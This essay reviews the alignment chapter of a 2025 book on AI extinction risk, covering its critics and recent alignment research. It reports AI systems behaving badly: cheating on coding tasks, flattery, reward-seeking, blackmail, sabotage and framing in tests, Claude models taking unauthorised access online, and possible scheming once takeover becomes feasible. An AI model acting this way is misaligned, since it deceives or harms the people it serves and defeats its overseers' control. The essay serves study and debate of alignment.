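# "An Alchemy, Not a Science": Yudkowsky and Soares on the state of AI alignment

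## What the chapter argues and how reviewers answered the comparison

"An Alchemy, Not a Science" is the eleventh chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI. The chapter is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares think this work is about as mature as alchemy was before chemistry. They conclude that nobody should rely on it to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning.

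In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build a superintelligence at the time, but changed course when he came to see how dangerous one could be. Soares joined in 2014 and is now MIRI's president. The first part of their book explains why they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, and the second tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Chapter 11 is in the last part, on what to do, where they call for an international halt. *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the chapter's web page, lists the questions it covers: how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence, where research into reading AI minds fits in, and whether people could simply direct AI to solve the problem.

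The book reached the New York Times bestseller list and divided its reviewers. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, noted that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less certain of its main premise. Collier thought it less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, liked its account of how little anyone understands the largest models, but it did not convince him.

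### What the chapter takes for granted

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a large AI model is mostly a list of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the weights start out random. An automated process then runs the model on an example and adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the model answers well. No engineer chose the final weights, and nobody can work out from them what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

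Training of this kind shapes behaviour, but it provides no way to specify a goal directly. *IABIED Book Review* illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that they always placed at the end of the level. When they later placed the coin at random, the AI kept heading for the far end and rarely collected it. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing in the process favoured the goal the researchers intended.

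Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect mistakes like this to be fatal. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the chapter's three comparisons. Engineers can't reach a space probe to repair it after launch, and three American Mars missions of the 1990s each failed in a different way. Nuclear reactors run on very thin margins. Enrico Fermi's first reactor was safe when each generation of neutrons was 0.06 per cent larger than the one before, but a later reactor, SL-1, blew up at 2.4 per cent. In computer security, an intelligent attacker can search a vast number of possibilities for the one the defenders overlooked.

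Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would combine all of these difficulties. They describe a gap between an AI too weak to resist correction and one that would win any fight, so the alignment method must be in place before an AI crosses the gap and must work afterward. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write, because the first serious failure to align a superintelligence would be fatal and the field could never learn from it. The chapter ends with an image of 12th-century alchemists trying to build a working nuclear reactor in deep space on the first attempt.

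### The argument

Chapter 11 begins with alchemists too. In SuperSummary's retelling, a king offers vast riches to whoever can turn lead into gold, and threatens to execute anyone who fails, along with his entire home town. A young alchemist thinks his partial successes make him the best candidate. His sister pleads with him to stay, and suggests that the city elders stop all the alchemists from going. He calls that impractical and adds that no principle of alchemy proves he can't succeed. He is right, but this shouldn't reassure the town, because a craft without a theory can't prove much either way.

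Without the story, the argument has three premises:

1. Alignment is an immature field. Its practitioners have recipes and hopes, and no theory of what works and why.
2. Plans from an immature field fail together, however many of them there are.
3. The no-retry condition rules out the usual way for a field to mature, which is to fail and learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI companies should not go ahead. The plans they discuss include Elon Musk's truth-seeking AI, Yann LeCun's submissive AI, and OpenAI's "superalignment", the idea of using AI to align more capable AI.

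Yudkowsky and Soares make the unusual claim that the companies' plans for survival fail together. If six plans each had, for illustration, a one-in-five chance of working, and their outcomes were independent, at least one would work about 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the outcomes are independent. On the book's website, in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they imagine a group of alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for making gold, none of which was going to work. Doctors who explained disease by the four humours could likewise have drawn up any number of treatments for rabies, and every one would have failed. All the plans lacked the same knowledge, so having more of them did not improve the odds.

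Neither goal was impossible in itself. Experts can now use atomic physics to turn tiny amounts of lead into gold, and doctors can easily treat rabies if they see the patient soon after the bite. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares say that aligning a superintelligence would take knowledge that nobody has today, not that it could never be done.

How is an outsider supposed to recognise an immature field? The same page gives a number of marks, which come down to these contrasts:

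| | Immature field | Mature field |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Researchers measure outputs, because that is easier than working out which readings mean danger | Researchers know which parts of an AI's thinking to monitor and what the signals mean |
| Prediction | People hope that the problem will turn out to be easy | Theories state what will change as an AI gets a little smarter, and researchers compare them with data |
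| Plans | Vague, with the hard parts left for the AIs to figure out | Precise technical descriptions of what works, what doesn't and why |
| Failures | Experts couldn't say afterwards what the AI had been thinking | Experts can guess likely faults in advance and settle the cause afterwards |

The chapter's example of measurement without theory is the *Titan*, a submersible that OceanGate used to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them when people said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because a hull could give way in milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at OceanGate recognised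 an emergency, and the submersible made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The OceanGate example is an imperfect fit because outside experts knew enough about submersibles to warn the company, so it is partly a case of a company ignoring a mature field. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference and think it makes AI the worse case, since AI has no comparable field. They point to laboratory experiments in which researchers induced AI systems to try to kill their operators. Nobody can say how much of that behaviour was role-play and how much was strategy.

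### Is alchemy the right comparison?

The machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi had already called his own field alchemy in a 2017 talk. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to people who propose plans for aligning AI. Proposals such as "We'll make them care about truth", they write, "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* was otherwise critical of the book's prose but found this passage particularly incisive, and agreed that people would call the same attitude grossly negligent in any other field where safety matters.

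Collier objects that the comparison is unfair to alchemists. She says early modern alchemical texts are painfully specific about procedure, and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares had a different fault in mind. Alchemists knew particular processes but not general principles, and in many cases this made them overconfident. Collier replied that in the heyday of European alchemy, the alchemists and the natural scientists were often the same people, that they cared about general principles as well, and that they don't seem to have been more arrogant than their contemporaries. She is probably right that the book gives a poor portrait of alchemists, but this makes little difference to the argument, because alchemists who kept careful notes still failed to make gold.

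A more damaging complaint is that alchemy may be the wrong kind of failure to compare AI safety to. One reviewer, who agrees that the risks of building a superintelligence are unacceptably high, finds AI safety more like trying to create an army that won't stage a coup than like alchemy, with its unbroken record of failure. Plenty of tests give moderately promising evidence that the soldiers will usually obey the civilian government, and the reasons soldiers sometimes disobey are not very mysterious. The main difficulty is checking that their training will hold in conditions it never covered. The reviewer guesses that researchers already know well over half of the basic ideas that safety requires, and mainly lack the evidence to confirm them.

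A commenter replied that this begs the question. Soldiers who reliably refuse to stage a coup must also know when to disobey an illegal order and when to listen to the courts instead of their commander. Anyone who could instil all that in an arbitrary intelligence would already have solved alignment. Another commenter thought that standard was too high, and that a few reasonable constraints might keep humans safe without the ability to instil whatever values we choose.

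The charge of begging the question seems fair against comparisons of this kind in general, and especially against this one. Governments do keep most armies loyal, but soldiers are human, and no army is cleverer than everyone who supervises it. The reviewer calls it difficult to achieve training that holds in new conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can do it. Still, people get decent results with armies without a complete theory. If such cases exist, a field's immaturity is not enough to show that all its plans will fail. One also has to show that the problem resembles gold-making, where partial knowledge was worth nothing, and two historical examples can't show that. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly argues that the analogies in Chapter 10 are informative but risk mistaken parallels when the technology has no clear precedent.

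### Is there only one try?

Kraus, writing for Lawfare, challenges the no-retry condition most strongly. He argues that companies could use today's AI systems to improve the safety of the next ones, and repeat the process with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI one can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from an AI that could kill everyone. Relying on the earlier methods, they say, would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests conducted only on Earth. Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break between the two kinds of AI. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming that machine intelligence will leap ahead past some threshold, much as human intelligence far surpassed that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger. Such a leap is far from certain, and without it the step-by-step approach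 could remain useful.

Collier explicitly raises the same objection to Chapters 10 and 11. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, developers will have more than one shot.

Harms thinks this treats two questions as one. Suppose astronomers detect a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt because failure would be global and irreversible, not because the asteroid is unfamiliar. Harms grants that a long, slow period of work on weaker AIs would probably improve alignment skills. Failures on those systems would be lessons from a related, easier problem.

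Harms also describes how a break could occur without any leap in capability. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over the world gains nothing by planning to, so it may never show a tendency to scheme. The first AI to put much effort into scheming might be one that does have a chance. Behaviour could then change abruptly even though capability rose smoothly, and the tests would have covered only the period before the change. This answers Kraus better than the Mars comparison does, though Harms presents it only as a possibility.

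Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, doubt in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is a dividing line. They offer Microsoft as an example of something in between, since it can't be switched off like a tool but couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control only in some circumstances, while people observe the problems and correct them. In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a related objection with a parable about enslaving dragons, in which it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up because the adults will roast you anyway. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter. They prefer the record of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far more controllable as the company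 released them, noticed problems and patched them.

A commenter on Harms's post stated the disagreement more exactly than either side had. The no-retry condition requires a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an attempt to align an AI so powerful that people lose control of the world if the attempt fails. Critics can deny that such a try will ever come, on the grounds that other safeguards will contain a failure at every stage. Or they can accept that it will come but argue that, after years of help from earlier AIs, getting it right the first time will no longer be far-fetched. Barnett and colleagues make the first argument. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is closer to the second, and expects the years before superintelligence to offer a number of opportunities to reduce the risk.

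Collier objects mainly to the word "will". She would accept that present methods *might* fail and that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high. But the book's title makes a stronger claim, and she doesn't think certainty is justified if progress is smooth. Harms, replying to her, conceded that the book does not prove that building a superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. This weakens the chapter less than one might expect, because a town that faced a one-in-three chance of execution would still have good reason to keep its alchemists at home. But the town would also have reason to ask how much the odds might improve with practice, and the chapter's premises exclude that question.

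### Can anyone test the claim?

Barnett and colleagues also object to the method of the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training produces AIs with the wrong goals. They count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models. They want a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, though they don't ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, the fear resembles suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Albergotti also found that there was "really no way to disprove" the book.

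Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that a logical argument is also evidence. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. This reply has some merit, but if the good behaviour of present models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, so is their bad behaviour. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct by recent models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, as just what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues see ordinary human vices in the same list.

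The claim that alignment is an immature field is easier to test than the claim that everyone will die, and a MIRI employee who joined the argument with Collier showed how. Collier had written that chatbots flatter their users for a comprehensible reason: flattery increases engagement, which makes money. The MIRI employee, citing Chapter 11, replied that nobody knows this. Alignment researchers favour a related explanation, that models learn flattery because the human raters who score their answers reward it. If so, flattery should increase as developers optimise a model harder for the raters' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper that the employee considers probably the best on the subject. Only one of three kinds of flattery increased with one method of optimising, and two of three increased over the course of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and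 receives scores. The model also flattered a good deal before that training began, which the explanation would not have predicted.

So the leading explanation for one of the best-known faults of current chatbots had mixed support. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the field, and it could have gone against them. If researchers could consistently predict how a model's conduct would change in its next, more capable version, they would have a strong case against the chapter.

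## The older charge that machine learning is alchemy

Critics had compared AI research to alchemy at least twice before Yudkowsky and Soares did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did so first, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. AI then meant programs that applied explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus saw an early success followed by a stall in every branch of it. In 1957 a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the three men's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

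Dreyfus thought the alchemists had gone wrong in the same way. Their success in distilling mercury from what looked like dirt kept them trying to make gold for several hundred years. People eventually made gold from lead, he noted, but only after they gave up the alchemists' methods and reached the level of the atomic nucleus. He expected AI to need a comparable change of level. Human thinking relies on a tolerance for ambiguity that he believed no digital computer could have, so he thought solving riddles and translating ordinary language would require a completely different kind of machine.

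Dreyfus was about half right. He saw that the field was stuck but misjudged what it would take to make progress. Researchers did have to give up writing the rules by hand, and today's networks resemble a machine that Claude Shannon imagined and Dreyfus quoted, in which no single component has a simple, easily described job. But these networks run on digital computers, and they translate very well.

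### Rahimi and Recht's talk

The second charge came from inside the field. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time Award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an earlier paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

He meant this partly as praise. He said that alchemy worked, and according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited it with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to dismantle 2,000 years of alchemical theory before modern chemistry and physics could take over. A recipe can be good even if its explanation is wrong, but the wrong explanation becomes a problem when someone relies on it to try something new.

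Rahimi was content for people to build photo-sharing services this way. He objected to using the same methods in systems that govern health care and shape civic debate, and said he wanted to live in a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". His objection depended on how much harm a failure could do. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test, and the failure they have in mind is human extinction.

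Much of the talk was about gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights in small steps during training. Rahimi ran it on about the simplest network that has more than one layer. Each of the two layers only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the network had to learn to copy a fixed rule of the same linear kind. The error fell quickly at first, then almost leveled off. Small changes to the weights could still have reduced it, because the network had not reached a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the error.

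The rule Rahimi chose had a condition number of 10²⁰. A linear rule stretches its inputs more in some directions than others, and the condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. If a rule with that condition number turned a circle into an ellipse one millimetre wide, the ellipse would be more than ten light years long.

A smaller case shows why this slows gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single weight in each of two layers, *u* and *v*, so that it multiplies its input by *uv*, and the correct multiplier is *s*. Gradient descent changes *u* in proportion to the error times *v*, and *v* in proportion to the error times *u*. If the two weights are similar in size, both are close to √*s* near the answer, and the error shrinks at a rate proportional to *s*. The larger network therefore learns slowly in any direction that the rule barely stretches, where *s* is small.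 Larger steps don't help, because the network would overshoot in the directions that the rule stretches most. The weakest direction takes longer to learn than the strongest by a factor roughly equal to the condition number.

A condition number of 10²⁰ seemed high to a colleague. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about sixteen significant digits, so a ratio that large could have made the example a mere curiosity. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht reported similar behaviour with a condition number of 10⁵, a much less exotic problem in which the millimetre-wide ellipse is only a hundred metres long.

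Another of the talk's examples turned out to be a software bug. Training had broken down after an engineer changed how some software rounds numbers, and Rahimi presented this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. Another colleague found that the new rounding had turned one setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that the algorithm was not at fault, but they stood by two other cases where merely changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers led gradient descent to very different solutions. The mistake rather supports their complaint, since two specialists had taken a bug for a fact about their main tool.

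*An Addendum to Alchemy* also argues that gradient descent looks so good because engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. They have in effect selected their networks to suit gradient descent, so another method that reduces the training error faster may do worse on new data. The success of the network and gradient descent together doesn't show which of them is responsible.

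### LeCun's answer

Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists, left to themselves, study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He compared calling the field alchemy to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded thermodynamics decades after Watt's engine.

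He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because the field had suffered from it before. Training a neural network usually led to a good answer but wasn't guaranteed to, so researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. LeCun compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. His list of the inferior methods they had preferred included "random feature methods", the subject of the paper that had just won Rahimi and Recht their award.

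In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he saw the problem as one of teaching and wasn't asking for more mathematics. LeCun had built up an intuition by running more experiments than almost anyone, but newcomers couldn't acquire it because researchers discuss whole models rather than their small parts. Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would pass the insight on. He agreed that the alchemical style speeds things up and fixes immediate problems, and he and Recht said in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they didn't want to slow the field down. They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain a complicated system, and to stop treating a better benchmark score as an explanation.

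LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that the simple theorems exist. According to Synced, he compared neural networks to the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity, for which physicists have no general formula. By then the two men disagreed about little. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, published in Science, Hutson (2018) reported that Rahimi and his collaborators had presented a paper the following April with more examples and some proposed remedies. Hutson distinguished the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached a particular conclusion, from Rahimi's question of why the methods for building such systems work at all.

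### What each critic meant by alchemy

Rahimi's alchemists make things that work but can't explain why, while Dreyfus's mistake an early success for a first step toward a goal that their methods will never reach. Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to Dreyfus, because partial successes also mislead their young alchemist. No documented link connects the chapter to either of the earlier charges, so it is safer to call them parallels than influences, though LeCun appears in two of the three disputes, including this one, where the chapter attacks his plan for a submissive AI.

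One can accept one of these charges and reject another. An AI model that writes working software is a product of alchemy in Rahimi's sense, and its users can test the software by running it. An aligned superintelligence is the gold in the chapter's analogy, and nobody has made one. Rahimi asked for better experiments while work continued at full speed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want the work to stop.

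LeCun's reply is a good answer to Rahimi. If a method works and engineers can repair what goes wrong, it seems reasonable to use it while the theory catches up, and the lost decade shows what can happen when people refuse. But steam engines became safe because boilers burst, sometimes killing the people nearby, and engineers built better ones. Every invention on LeCun's list had a long period of failures that the rest of the world survived. Under the no-retry condition, superintelligence won't allow such a period. If the condition is true, practical skill might still be enough the first time, but the history of steam is no evidence that it will be. If the condition is false, and failures start small and grow in a way that people can learn from, as Barnett and colleagues expect, then the right precedents are LeCun's examples rather than the alchemists.

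His list is also selective. It leaves out nuclear reactors and space probes, which Yudkowsky and Soares like to compare with AI and for which the theory came first. Physicists understood a good deal about nuclear fission before Enrico Fermi built a reactor, and the laws of motion were more than two centuries old when the first space probes flew. The list also could not include an invention that never arrived because nobody had the theory it needed, as was true of alchemical gold for most of history.

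Cryptography is perhaps a better precedent than gold or steam. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post in which a theorist defends starting with simple cases, mentions that the theorist often compares early cryptography to alchemy when teaching its history. Codemakers, like the people who hope to control a superintelligence, have to worry about an intelligent opponent. For centuries they had clever tricks but no theory, and opponents kept breaking their ciphers. Cryptography eventually became a science, but its practitioners had all those broken ciphers to learn from.

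### How far theory had come by 2026

Rahimi's description still largely holds. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic, but they write that understanding "remains primitive". Engineers still train networks with methods they found mostly by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work.

The fourteen researchers nevertheless see a theory emerging, and they too compare its position with that of thermodynamics after the steam engine. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight at every step of training, so the difficulty is complexity rather than hidden information. Some simplified networks already have exact solutions, including deep linear networks, the type used in Rahimi's stalling example. Simple formulas called scaling laws help developers decide how to divide their computing power, and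 other methods let them tune settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one. In these areas the field does have theories that make numerical predictions, which is one of the marks of maturity that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

These successes mostly concern how well a network learns, and much less what goals it will have. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory deals mainly with broad statistics and emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. That is sensible for physics and for budgeting a training run, but alignment depends on what a model does in rare situations unlike its training, and averages may be of very little help in predicting that. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the things a mature theory should provide, so those foundations are still a goal.

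A smaller body of work covers how reinforcement learning changes a model's conduct, which is closer to the chapter's concern. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training produces reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score, rather than behavior that just happens to score well. The hypothesis is that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that suits one kind of task earns reward only there, but working out what the grader rewards could earn reward on every kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

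Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which appeared on 3 December 2026, is more general. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They say that people have mostly argued about these pressures in words until now. They verified the framework on a range of training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

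Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had published a related theory the month before. They borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that one can read directly from a model's answers, it reduces to

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's answers, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *ω* tends to be high for answers with high *s*. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and one step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 55 per cent. This can happen even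 if the training doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to score well.

They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. In different runs, the suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. After training, the researchers gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The example question has four options, so a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time, and a model that can't do the sum does much better by following a suggestion that is right half the time. The equation closely tracked the change throughout training.

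This explains one route to flattery more clearly than the theory about human raters did. But to calculate *ω*, Soubki and colleagues need the model's probabilities both before and after each training step, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. One can guess the direction in advance by checking whether a trait goes along with reward, but that is much weaker than predicting how the next, more capable model will behave. The prediction about varied training goes further, and developers can test it by changing the mix of tasks while keeping the computing power fixed. If the prediction proves right, alignment researchers will have a theory of the kind the chapter says they lack, and it will imply that training a model on a wider range of tasks makes it more likely to pursue reward.

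## Three plans the chapter rejects: truth-seeking AI, submissive AI and reading AI minds

No one yet has a theory that predicts what an AI will want, so developers have to bet on a plan. In Chapter 11, Yudkowsky and Soares reject Elon Musk's plan to make AI care about truth and Yann LeCun's plan to make it submissive. They are less critical of interpretability, research that tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, but they also reject it as a plan.

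### Truth-seeking AI

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. In a television interview that year, he argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two objections, which they restate on the book's website in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. The first is that nobody knows how to engineer an exact desire into an AI, so xAI couldn't make one that robustly cares about truth. The second is that such an AI would be lethal even if xAI could make it, because keeping humans happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. This second objection is their reply to Musk. Being interesting would protect people only if studying them yielded more truth than anything else the AI could do with the same resources. Even then it wouldn't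 protect their freedom, since biologists keep many interesting animals in cages.

In 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares had finished writing the book, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided it had good evidence for them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) recounts that Grok, for a brief period, sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He had tried changing the system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He then proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

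Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan misfired for the most basic reason they had given. That is mostly fair, though a line in a system prompt is not a serious attempt to instil a love of truth, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if xAI made one. xAI failed at something more elementary. It asked for bold claims backed by good evidence, got claims that lacked it, and its chief executive couldn't fix this by rewording the request. If a developer can't reliably get a behaviour it has spelled out, it is hard to see how it could install a desire. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, blames such episodes on how poorly anyone understands where a model's character traits come from, and it includes its own models in this.

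The episode doesn't affect the second objection, which concerns a superintelligence that actually values truth above everything else, because Grok is not one. Musk could avoid the objection by giving the AI other values too, but then people's survival would depend on those values, and he would need a plan for instilling them.

### Submissive AI

LeCun, who defended machine learning against Rahimi's charge of alchemy in 2017, wants to change the design of AI systems instead of relying on training to give them good goals. In his design the objective is a separate part. A "world model" predicts the outcome of each possible action, a cost module scores those outcomes, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers build guardrails into the scoring. If a household robot has to fetch coffee quickly, a guardrail could assign an enormous cost to any plan that moves its arm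 fast near a person, and the search would then discard those plans. The system would be submissive because it could act only on the objectives people gave it, within limits they had set.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the main account of this idea is a presentation with so few specifics that it is hard to criticise. Their general objection is that companies grow their AIs and cannot make them care about laws and guardrails, just as they cannot make them care about a wonderful future for everyone. They also quote LeCun, who in 2023 called language models "very difficult to control and steer" and said that for this reason nobody would give them agency or let them loose on the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that doing so would be crazy, but point out that companies are doing it anyway. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, a language model that ran in an automatic loop and could post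 anything on Twitter.

There are worse examples from 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in a security-testing environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In both cases, the testers had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

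So LeCun was wrong about what companies would do, but he seems to have been right about language models, and neither point is a flaw in his design. Most of the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares use against him is about systems that he also thinks are unsafe. In a language model, training has to produce the abilities and the goals together, which is how the CoinRun AI learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. If engineers write the objective themselves, that mistake needn't happen. The reviewer who compared AI safety to training a loyal army is disappointed that the book doesn't advocate separating an AI's goals from its world model, which would make the goals easier to influence. The reviewer also sees some irony in the possibility that LeCun will do more good here than the heads of AI companies who profess to worry about safety.

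Still, much of the difficulty remains even with a separate objective. The robot's guardrail refers to a person, but the robot has to recognise people through its world model, which is itself a grown network. Engineers would have to find the numbers in it that stand for "person", and be confident that they still would in unfamiliar situations. Searching for the plan that scores best on the objective makes this harder, because the search will tend to find cases where the world model wrongly predicts that nobody gets hurt, and a more powerful search will find more of them. Musk's second problem also applies, since an objective can work exactly as its designers wrote it and still be the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't refuted the design, but LeCun would need an answer to both problems before anyone could rely on it.

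### Can training give an AI a lasting character?

Companies mostly try to make AI well-behaved by training a language model to act helpful and friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that friendliness to fail once the AI has new options. They say our ancestors might have seemed to care about eating healthy meals, but we have the same appetites and choose Oreos now that we can make them.

They also warn against assuming that the companies have better plans in private, because a company can employ plenty of experts and still be incompetent at something that hardly affects its profits. For example, banks were still demanding gibberish passwords in 2025, although a long, memorable password is much harder for a machine to guess than a shorter string of gibberish. The author of the American guidelines that recommended gibberish had apologised in 2017.

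Anthropic has gone beyond slogans on at least one subject, how to train an AI's character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fictional test in which an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model was in a situation where it could act, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, probably including a lot of science fiction about AIs. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

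They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in several ways. The rates below are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, often a short word.

| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
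| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most relevant to the chapter. In them the user has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, yet training on them changed what Claude did when it had a dilemma of its own and the power to act. The resulting model also performed best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

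Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train a model on imitations of the tests, because this hides misalignment from the test without doing much to reduce it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

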